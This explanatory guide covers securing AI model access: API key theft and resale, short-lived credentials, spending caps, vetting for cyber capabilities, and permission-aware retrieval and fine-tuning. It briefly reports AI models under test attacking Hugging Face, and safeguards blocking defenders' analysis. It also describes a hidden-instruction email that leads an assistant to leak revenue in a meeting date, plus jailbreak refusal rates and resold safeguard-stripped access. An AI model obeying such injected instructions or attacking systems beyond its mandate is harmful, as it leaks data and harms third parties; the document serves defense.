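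The software can also send the provider a label for each person, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends it for products with individual users but does not require it. OpenAI suggests using a session number for visitors who haven't logged in and, for everyone else, hashing the username or email address, which converts it into a string that doesn't show the original. A plain hash gives limited privacy, since anyone with a list of staff emails can hash them all and look for a match. Mixing in a secret that only the retailer holds prevents this.

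The main benefit of identifiers is that a provider can penalize only the user responsible. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that they let OpenAI block one end user instead of the whole organization. According to *User tracking* from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, requests without an identifier share a single identity, so a block that one user triggers can affect the entire account.

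An identifier carries no permissions, and the provider has to trust the retailer to send the right one. It can also point to the wrong person. If a customer writes an abusive ticket and Priya asks the assistant to summarize it, the request carries Priya's identifier. The retailer might do better to send the customer's identifier when the software processes tickets automatically, and to keep Priya's for requests she writes.

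### How keys leak and who buys them

An API key works for whoever holds it. OpenAI warns that developers often leak keys by putting them in web pages or mobile apps, where any user can extract them, or by saving them in code that they later publish. Keys in private code are safer, but a breach can expose them too. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* also warns against sending a key as part of a web address, where people who scan addresses can find it.

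The retailer avoids the first leak because its key stays on its server. Anthropic also has an option for iPhone and Mac apps that call its API directly. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, the app proves through Apple's attestation service that it is a genuine copy, and receives a one-hour token that can be used only to send messages to the model.

The default key for an OpenAI service account can read and write the whole project, so a thief can run up charges and may also be able to download or delete files that contain customers' tickets. The risk to those files is the strongest reason to restrict the key's permissions on the day someone creates it.

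Thieves can also sell access. Microsoft sued one such group, which it calls Storm-2139, in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four alleged members, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group used customers' login credentials exposed in public sources to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. It then altered what the services could do and resold the access, with instructions for producing harmful content such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divided the participants into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

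In a case like this, the access check works as designed. The key is valid and its owner has the right to use the model, so the provider's records show the victim making the requests. Resale also undermines customer identity checks, because the provider has vetted the victim and not the buyer.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This doesn't establish how much of the resold access comes from stolen keys, since resellers could also open accounts under false names or share accounts they pay for. Attackers can also use open models instead, so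 protecting keys better would remove only some of their options. It would still keep the retailer from paying for the attacks or having to explain them.

OpenAI lets customers list the network addresses that may use their API account. It rejects requests from any other address even if the key is valid, so the list protects the account even after a key is stolen. An address list suits the live assistant, which always calls from the same servers, better than developers who work from home.

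### Short-lived credentials

A safer arrangement is to have no permanent key to steal. Cloud platforms can already vouch for the programs that run on them by issuing signed tokens that expire quickly. Under workload identity federation, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, the retailer's server exchanges such a token for temporary access to the model. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* sets out the process:

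1. An administrator tells OpenAI which platform to trust, and which program on it may act as which service account.
2. The server obtains a signed token from its platform and presents it to OpenAI.
3. OpenAI verifies the token and compares its details with the administrator's rules for that service account.
4. If exactly one rule matches, OpenAI returns an access token. If several match, it refuses.

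The administrator can narrow the token's permissions but cannot extend them beyond those of the service account. The token in OpenAI's example lasts an hour, after which the server repeats the exchange.

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its life and nobody notices, the thief can use it for half that life on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. These figures assume the thief gets only the credential, because someone who controls the server can keep requesting new tokens. Anthropic, which offers the same kind of exchange, also warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier can undermine it. For example, if a permanent cloud password can produce the signed tokens, a thief who steals the password can keep exchanging them for new credentials.

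A matching rule can accept any token whose details begin with certain text, so a broad rule might admit every experimental branch of the retailer's code along with the approved release. OpenAI recommends exact matches where possible.

### Rotation and expiry

Some programs will keep using keys, and the retailer should replace those keys regularly. The safe order is to create the new key, switch the application to it, confirm that it works, and only then revoke the old one.

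Since September 10, OpenAI's customers have been able to set expiry dates on project keys, and administrators can impose a maximum lifetime on new keys. Mistral, a French model provider, has a similar policy. Its *API key expiration policy* specifies that the policy does not affect existing keys, even those with no expiry date. An administrator who turns on such a policy should therefore also look for old keys, which are the most likely to have leaked already.

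Keys can also outlive the people who made them. Anthropic now has three types, which stop working at different times:

| Key type | Acts as | Stops when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | The user who owns it | The user leaves the organization |
| Service account | The service account | An administrator archives the account |
| Workspace (legacy) | Nobody in particular | It expires, or someone disables it, deletes it or archives the workspace |

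In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Workspaces*, keys generally survived their creator's removal, so a developer who had copied one could keep using it after leaving. Only keys for Anthropic's coding tool were tied to a person. A personal key now stops working when its owner leaves, but copied legacy keys and service account keys still work. Anthropic advises customers to replace all legacy keys, and the retailer should also replace any service account key that a departing developer could have copied. The retailer should not try to avoid this work by running the live assistant on a developer's personal key, because the assistant would stop when the developer leaves.

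Key expiry can also cause failures. Anthropic doesn't allow changes to a key's expiry date after someone creates the key. It emails a warning seven days before expiry for keys that last at least 14 days, and one day before for keys that last at least seven days but less than 14. It sends no warning for shorter-lived keys, so a retailer that chooses three-day keys needs software to replace them.

### Spending caps

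A spending cap limits the bill from a stolen key only if it stops requests, which OpenAI's caps have not always done. When project budgets appeared in May 2024, OpenAI would reject requests over the limit, according to the settings page (Willison, 2024). A post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes different wording, under which requests continued and the budget only triggered alerts. OpenAI added hard limits on July 22, 2026. They are optional, so an administrator who enters a monthly figure without turning on enforcement still gets only a notification.

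Suppose the live project normally costs $2,000 a month and has a hard limit of $3,000. If a thief gets the key on the first of the month, the retailer loses at most about $3,000, or possibly slightly more because enforcement isn't instant. But the limit counts all spending in the project, so once the total reaches $3,000, the assistant stops working until someone raises the limit or the next month begins. If nobody has revoked the key by then, the thief can start again. The retailer therefore needs an alert well below the limit to have time to act before the assistant stops.

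Separate projects help to contain the outage. If the test project has its own $200 limit, losing its key need not use up the live assistant's budget. However, OpenAI's *Spend limits* also describes a cap on the whole organization's spending. If the retailer sets that cap below the sum of the project limits, heavy spending in one project can shut down the others.

Rate limits control how quickly a thief can spend money. If the assistant never needs more than 20 requests a minute, a limit of 40 leaves room for a busy day and gives the staff longer to respond to the alert. Neither rate limits nor spending limits protect the files in the project, since a thief can download a customer list with a few cheap requests.

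## Vetting users before granting hazardous capabilities

A thief who steals the retailer's key usually gets a model that anyone with a credit card could rent. But some abilities, mainly hacking, are dangerous enough that providers want to know more about callers than whether they pay. Suppose the retailer's web shop runs on software with a published flaw. Dana, the retailer's security engineer, installs the patch and wants to test it by attacking a test copy of the shop. She asks a model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Someone who wants to break into unpatched shops could send an identical request.

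Refusing the request would stop Dana from testing her patch, but complying would also help the burglar. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code". Since the text of the request isn't enough to decide whether the model should comply, the provider has to consider who is asking and why. This is a form of attribute-based control in which the attributes are a verified identity and an approved purpose.

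OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ by level of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw, while the same model under trusted access wrote it. The trusted-access version then declined to run the exploit against a live website and offered safer checks. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for users who had passed stricter vetting, built the attack. The published exchange includes no proof that the user owned the website, so vetting the account had to substitute for verifying the target.

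### OpenAI's program, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model was OpenAI's first to reach "high" on the company's own scale of cybersecurity risk. *Cyber Safety* said OpenAI aimed for very few users to need to join the program. By April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to the company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Individuals could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the best tools still required a separate application.

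The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity suite, and since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and vulnerability research.

OpenAI had two barriers against misuse: filters outside the model that screen requests, and refusals trained into the model itself. At launch, Blue approval removed the filters but left the trained refusals, while Red approval gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each setup completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference on these requests, but the test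 did not cover the routine defensive tasks that Blue is meant for.

These are the current rules, according to OpenAI:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards* | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
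| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a further approval |

*On GPT-6 Astra, Blue users get fewer refusals if their organization also has Red approval.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. OpenAI does not let its support staff override a failed verification. Daybreak is not available in every region.

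A company fills in a form and then verifies its business through Persona. OpenAI may ask about the company's security capabilities, the defensive work it plans to do and the account it will use. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

### Turning on access for each request

Approval changes nothing by itself. If the retailer gets Blue approval, Dana's program receives fewer refusals only after several further steps, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes:

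1. An owner of the retailer's OpenAI organization turns on Blue for one project. The Default project is not eligible, and a project owner cannot change the setting.
2. Dana's program uses a key from that project.
3. The program names a model that Blue covers, such as GPT-6 Sol.
4. The request sets a field called `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue`.

A mistake in any one of these leaves Dana with standard safeguards. GPT-6.1 Terra applies standard safeguards when a request omits the field, but it is the only model for which OpenAI spells out the default. A program can also set the field to `standard`. Setting the field on every request is safest because the result then doesn't depend on a model's default.

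People who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT account get access through their user profile instead. A workspace owner enables it for a role, and the user then switches it on before making a request. Both arrangements resemble activating a role for one session in RBAC.

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, each Blue approval applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product. OpenAI also forbids using Daybreak for customer-facing traffic, so the retailer needs a separate project for Dana's work. Otherwise, strangers' tickets would reach a model with fewer refusals. Approval covers only the model, so the retailer still has to make sure that Dana's tools can reach only the test copy.

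### How a rating decided who could use Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer.

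OpenAI released Astra two days later but restricted its advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access program, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. Blue users were supposed to get access next, but three months later they still get standard safeguards on Astra unless their organization has Red approval.

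The ratings also affect access to the specialist models. Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "High". GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical", requires separate approval and, by default, accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

OpenAI released Astra itself to the general public, so its restriction on hazardous capabilities depends on the model refusing to help. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who finds a prompt among the other 8.5% can still get help without OpenAI's approval. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

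### Anthropic's three tiers

In April, Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 organizations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasts this with OpenAI's plan to verify thousands of people, and quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

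The two companies have since partly traded places. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to offer a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 6 it has had three tiers, all of which include newer Mythos models, so an individual can now apply for defensive use of Mythos but not for reduced refusals on Astra. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the tiers:

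| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

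Dana's work probably falls under Defense, which covers confirming that a flaw is real. An individual applicant shows a government ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organization also supplies its registration details. Red Team applicants need evidence of a track record. An established testing firm can cite a recent credit for discovering a flaw, for example. A smaller firm without this evidence needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about its services, and either a redacted report or a client reference. Anthropic and the US government review every Specialized application together.

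The security requirements also rise with the tier. Defense organizations must use multifactor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From December 15 they must use a login method that resists phishing, and replace long-lived keys with short-lived credentials. Red Team organizations must also have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Every administrator counts toward the user limit, so a Red Team organization with ten administrators has room for 65 other people. If it exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose this access until it complies again.

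Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models can use the program internally without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Some uses stay blocked in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Any request is also blocked if the user states a malicious intent, though few attackers are likely to do so.

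Using the program on a customer's behalf requires further approval. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff run the model and deliver finished work, and from some defensive products, but not yet from products whose customers can prompt the model. Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that someone with direct access has much more opportunity to try to steer the model toward harm than someone who receives only a patch.

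### A similar program for biology

Biology raises the same problem, since vaccine research can involve knowledge that would also help someone cause an outbreak. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organizations, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders (such as regular access reviews) and a named person who oversees use of the program. They must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

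OpenAI runs a separate program for GPT-Rosalind, its model specialized for life sciences. The program began with US companies in April and opened to eligible organizations worldwide in September, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic also keeps approvals separate by field, so its cybersecurity program leaves the biology safeguards in place.

### Who gets shut out

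In May, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, objected that both companies' restricted programs still excluded independent researchers, open-source maintainers and mid-sized vendors. Both companies now accept individuals for defensive work, which addresses part of the objection. Individuals still can't apply for the offensive tiers, even though some find flaws for a living.

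Vetting can also fail defenders who are in a hurry. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards hindered the work, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier blames American companies' limits on access. According to the security news site teiss, OpenAI replied that it had since given Hugging Face trusted access.

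Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a practitioner who got approval three hours after being blocked by Anthropic's safeguards. That is one case, and the practitioner had a public record of security work, so the retailer would do better to apply before it has an emergency, particularly if it needs Red Team access.

Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the ID images, and Anthropic can view them there but doesn't copy them or train models on them. Anthropic may still have to disclose them in response to a legal demand. A researcher who works under a pseudonym may find that unacceptable, and Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that identity checks may drive some users to other services. Retaining conversations carries a different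 risk, because Dana's may describe vulnerabilities in the shop that nobody has patched yet. The providers' best argument for retention is that they can't investigate misuse they have no record of.

### Who gets through

An ID check establishes who someone is, which deters people who fear being caught but doesn't reveal what they intend. Stricter vetting stops more attackers but also turns away more defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are attackers. A process that rejects 90% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else admits five attackers and turns away 995 legitimate applicants. These numbers are invented, but when attackers are a small minority, it is hard to stop most of them without also turning away many more legitimate applicants.

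The checks can malfunction. OpenAI acknowledged a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. This suggests some people had gained access without a proper check.

Outsiders can also get in through someone else's access. In April, an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. It reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of impact on its core systems. Vetting the 40 organizations more carefully would not have helped. Hardware keys and short-lived credentials make approved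 accounts harder to steal, but an insider can still misuse an account, so providers also monitor approved accounts.

The most basic objection to vetting is that attackers can use a model that requires no approval. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safety controls. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models in two security evaluations in June. But its developer, Z.ai, chose to restrict its next model, GLM-5.3, to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

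Anthropic replies that restricted access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have comparable models. This is a reasonable case for vetting, but it implies that the benefit is temporary and depends on defenders getting access early. Each month a legitimate team waits for approval uses up some of that time.

### Evidence on effectiveness

OpenAI's completion rates show that the tiers change what users can get from a model, but not that the right people are in each tier. In one testimonial from OpenAI's August announcement, the technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps says GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. But OpenAI chose the customer, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of a better model.

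The companies' program descriptions omit the most useful figures: how many applicants they reject, how many approved accounts they later suspend for misuse, and how often attackers get in through stolen accounts. A low rate of detected misuse could mean that the vetting works, but it could also mean that the monitoring misses some misuse or that attackers have gone elsewhere.

With the provider's consent, an outside tester could partly measure how well vetting works by submitting applications under invented identities alongside applications from real researchers with little public record. The results would give the rates of false approvals and false refusals for each tier. Measuring how much harm vetting prevents would be much harder, because it requires knowing what the rejected attackers did next.

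## Limiting the data a model can use to what its audience may see

Vetting determines who may use a model, but not what information the model has when it answers them. If the retailer's assistant can search every company file, Priya could ask an ordinary question about refunds and get an answer drawn from the finance manager's private notes. The surest way to prevent this is to keep the notes out of the text the model receives.

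### How retrieval works

Most assistants find documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and adds the best matches to the prompt:

1. Ahead of time, the software splits each document into passages.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The software stores the passages and their vectors in an index.
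4. When Priya asks a question, the software converts it into a vector too.
5. The index returns the passages with the closest vectors, say the top ten.
6. The software adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

None of these steps involves permissions. The index is a copy, so the access list on the original file doesn't protect the copied passages unless the software also copies the list and checks it.

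### Filtering before or after the search

The easiest place to check permissions is after step 5, by dropping any result that Priya isn't allowed to read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers this insufficient alone, because the index has already returned the restricted passage and a single faulty filter would let it reach the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG, cites a test by Namboothiri in which searching first and checking afterward exposed unauthorized passages in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts what the search returned, since a working filter would remove those passages before the model saw them.

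Filtering afterward also loses useful results. Suppose Priya may read 5% of the passages, and those are no more likely than others to match her question. A top-ten search then returns an average of 0.5 passages she may read, and about 60% of searches return none that she may read. The software can fetch 200 results instead of ten, but any number chosen in advance may be too small.

Alternatively, the system can store access attributes with each passage and search only the passages Priya may read, so all ten results are usable. The survey reports a test of 1,000 queries in which enforcing permissions inside the database cut leaks between customers of a shared system from 0.2% to zero. Leaks quickly came back when the stored attributes were imperfect or the software had to infer permissions from ordinary language.

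This takes more computation. Moving a folder to another team means updating every passage from every file in it. Many vector indexes also search by following links between similar passages, and a search that must skip thousands of forbidden ones can become slow or miss good matches. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) compares ways to reduce this overhead, such as building extra indexes for common combinations of permissions.

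A company can also give each group its own index. A search of one index cannot return anything from another, but the company has to duplicate every document that two groups share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an insurance company that uses all three methods. The insurer filters before the search, checks again afterward, and keeps the most restricted class of documents in a separate index. The retailer could do the same, with job applications in the separate index.

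Researchers have also tried to build permissions into the vectors themselves, for example by rotating them differently under each policy so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes several such schemes. An explicit filter has the advantage that the retailer's auditor can read it.

### When permissions change after indexing

If an administrator removes Marco's access to a folder at noon and the index copies permissions at midnight, the assistant can keep showing him the folder's contents for 12 more hours. Microsoft calls this a "stale permissions window" in a white paper that compares its Copilot assistant with rival products. The paper distinguishes synced connectors, which copy files into an outside index, from federated ones, which query the original system for each request. In tests in May 2026, the synced connectors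 for ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise applied permissions as of the last sync. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this finding, but any index that stores copied permissions would have the same kind of delay.

Querying the original system every time avoids the delay, though searches may be slower. A reasonable compromise is to search the index with the stored permissions, then check in the original system whether Priya may still open the ten files that came back. Newly granted permissions still won't work until the next sync, which is annoying but doesn't leak anything.

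The check has to cover titles and previews as well as contents. In one of Microsoft's tests, Claude Enterprise told a user outside a site's allowed groups that it had found the file, and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata.

### Checking everyone who will see the answer

These filters check a document against one person's permissions, but several people often read the answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a chief financial officer who adds an assistant to a shared Slack channel under the CFO's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget. The assistant confirms that the CFO may read the salary files, then posts an answer that shows everyone in the channel what the CEO earns. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing this kind of access.

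Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a strict rule: a system may use content only if everyone involved in the interaction is authorized to see it. If *P* is the set of participants and R(*p*) is the set of documents that person *p* may read, the model may use only

usable(*P*) = ⋂ R(*p*), taken over every *p* in *P*

An equivalent test for a single document is that its access list must include everyone in *P*.

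Suppose Priya, her supervisor Lena and the contractor Marco share a channel, and Lena asks the assistant how to handle a faulty batch of kettles. Twelve documents would help:

| Useful documents | Number | Priya | Lena | Marco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns policy and product manuals | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priya's tickets about the kettles | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisors' notes on disputed refunds | 2 | No | Yes | No |
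| Marco's review of past replies | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total each may read | 12 | 9 | 12 | 5 |

Only the four public-facing documents out of the twelve pass the rule. Without Marco in the channel, the assistant could use nine. Marco alone could also read more than these four, because the rule excludes his review, which Priya may not see. In a channel with 50 members, the assistant may be left with little beyond the staff handbook.

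Lena can get a fuller answer by asking in private. Bhatt and colleagues also let the system ask for the user's explicit consent before using a document that another participant may not read. If the assistant acts without human review, it must leave the document out. Consent works better if the request names the document, because reading the finished draft may not reveal a leak. In their main example, an outsider, Bob, emails Alice a hidden instruction. When she asks her assistant to draft a reply, it looks up a project's revenue and proposes a meeting on a date that encodes the figure. The reply looks normal, so Alice sends it. Under the rule, Bob counts as a participant, so the revenue file never reaches the model.

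Customers are also part of the audience for the emails that the support assistant drafts. When it drafts one, it may use only the customer's own orders and tickets, along with public pages. This limit would prevent someone from using a ticket to extract another customer's address, because the other customer's order would never enter the prompt. It would also exclude the internal refund guidelines that Priya needs. The retailer can use one request to advise Priya and another to draft the email, provided the software doesn't carry the first answer into the second request.

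A channel's audience can also grow, and new members can usually read earlier answers that the assistant wrote for a smaller group. The retailer should therefore either hide old messages from new members or treat everyone who could join as a participant.

Saved text needs the same treatment, including the notes that some assistants keep from past conversations and search later. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested such a memory and found that, with no permission check, forbidden items got into 82% of 100,000 prompts. When the software checked permissions before ranking the items, none got through, and the search found more of what the audience was allowed to see because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. Filtering after ranking did just as well, but each search fetched 20 items and the test had only eight distractors, too few to crowd out the right ones. A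 note based on several documents should be available only to people who are on all of those documents' access lists. Similarly, an assistant that caches answers should reuse one only for an audience that may see all its sources. Otherwise Priya could receive an answer written for Lena that draws on documents Priya may not see.

### Access to fine-tuned models

Filtering can't help once restricted files are in the model's weights. A fine-tuned model can repeat training text word for word or reveal its substance in a paraphrase, and it has no record of which file a sentence came from. Bhatt and colleagues point to evidence that larger models memorize more. They therefore apply the same rule to training. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorized to read every document in its training data:

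users(*M*) ⊆ ⋂ ACL(*d*), taken over every training document *d*

Here ACL(*d*) is the document's access control list, the set of people who may read it. This is another reason for the retailer not to train on restricted files in the Default project on OpenAI's platform.

Training a model on more documents generally reduces the number of people who may use it. If the administrator already knows who needs the model, the software selects the documents that all of those users may read. Otherwise, it has to search for a good combination of documents and users. Bhatt and colleagues represent the access lists as a graph that links each document to the people or groups who may read it. They then look for a biclique, which is a set of documents and a set of readers in which every reader is linked to every document.

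Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so they use a shortcut. The software takes each distinct access list in turn, collects all the documents that everyone on it may read, and adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It keeps the combination with the highest product of readers and documents. Suppose the retailer has 60 employees and 1,000 files:

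| Model for | Readers | Documents | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All employees | 60 | 200 | 12,000 |
| Support staff and supervisors | 40 | 700 | 28,000 |
| Supervisors only | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The method chooses the second row. The product is crude because it treats every document as equally valuable, and Bhatt and colleagues suggest weighting documents by importance.

Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own files, uses a version of this method. An administrator chooses the security groups that will use the model, and the software excludes any file those groups can't access. According to Microsoft, the software also suggests other groups so that it can safely include more files. The product was still in early access in May 2026. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many files or users the method covers in practice.

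The guarantee applies to the access lists as they were at the time of training. If a manager restricts a file the next day, the model still contains what it learned from that file. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, states that Copilot Tuning trains on snapshots that don't update when the source files change. Administrators can block a tuned agent immediately, and deleting the agent also deletes its model and snapshot. Bhatt and colleagues leave the handling of changes to access lists as an open problem.

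Under this rule, the retailer can't fine-tune the support assistant on real tickets, because the assistant's replies go to customers, and no customer may read another customer's tickets. Invented tickets are the safest substitute.

### Separate adapters for separate data

Training a separate model for every group would be expensive. A cheaper option is to train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the behavior of a shared base model. The most common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A company can train one adapter on support files and another on finance files, then load only the adapters that the user may access.

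*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with text from 21 websites, each representing a separate access level. The test gave the model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so a low score suggests the model has learned the text.

| Base model | Perplexity with access | Perplexity without access |
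| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The software picked the right adapter for 69% to 81% of documents. A wrong choice makes the answer worse but doesn't leak anything, because the software considers only adapters the user may access. Adapters also make data easier to remove, because the company retrains only the adapter trained on the deleted file. This was up to 80 times more efficient than retraining on everything.

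Users with access to several datasets are harder to serve. When Fleshman and colleagues combined the two best-matching adapters, Mistral's perplexity rose to 34.8, which is worse than having no access to the right adapter. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared three solutions: running the adapters together and averaging their effects, merging their weights, and training a new adapter for each combination. It measured how much accuracy the model lost when it used the wrong adapters. A larger loss means that having the right permissions makes more difference. On one set of factual questions, with two datasets per user, the loss was 0.20 for averaging, 0.18 for merging and 0.59 for training a new adapter.

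Training a new adapter for each combination therefore works best, but *n* datasets have up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten datasets. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer. Better merging would avoid the problem, but *PermDoRA* (2026) tried a more sophisticated method and found no consistent gain over plain averaging.

Jayaraman and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell from the model's behavior which dataset's adapter was active. With one dataset per user, the average scores ranged from 0.93 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that the adapters differ and that the software loads the right one. The data itself is protected because an adapter can't reveal files it wasn't trained on.

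That protection depends on what unauthorized users get instead. *Secure LLM inference* (Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues) describes IBM's open-source system, in which a gateway checks the user's role before the request reaches the model, and people without permission get only the base model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes sending them to a second adapter designed to reveal less. In one test on court records, attempts to infer personal details succeeded 22.0% of the time with the correct key and 3.6% without it. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, but the base model is the safer fallback.

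### Cleaning, filtering and private training

Bhatt and colleagues argue that other defenses are "fundamentally probabilistic", meaning they reduce the chance of a leak without ruling it out. This is clearly true of prompt cleaning, which tries to detect and remove malicious instructions. If a detector misses 1% of attacks and misses are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

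Output filters scan the answer for sensitive content such as card numbers. They can't detect revenue disguised as a meeting date, and they generally can't determine whether the reader is allowed to see a given fact. They are still useful for catching accidental disclosures that nobody has tried to disguise.

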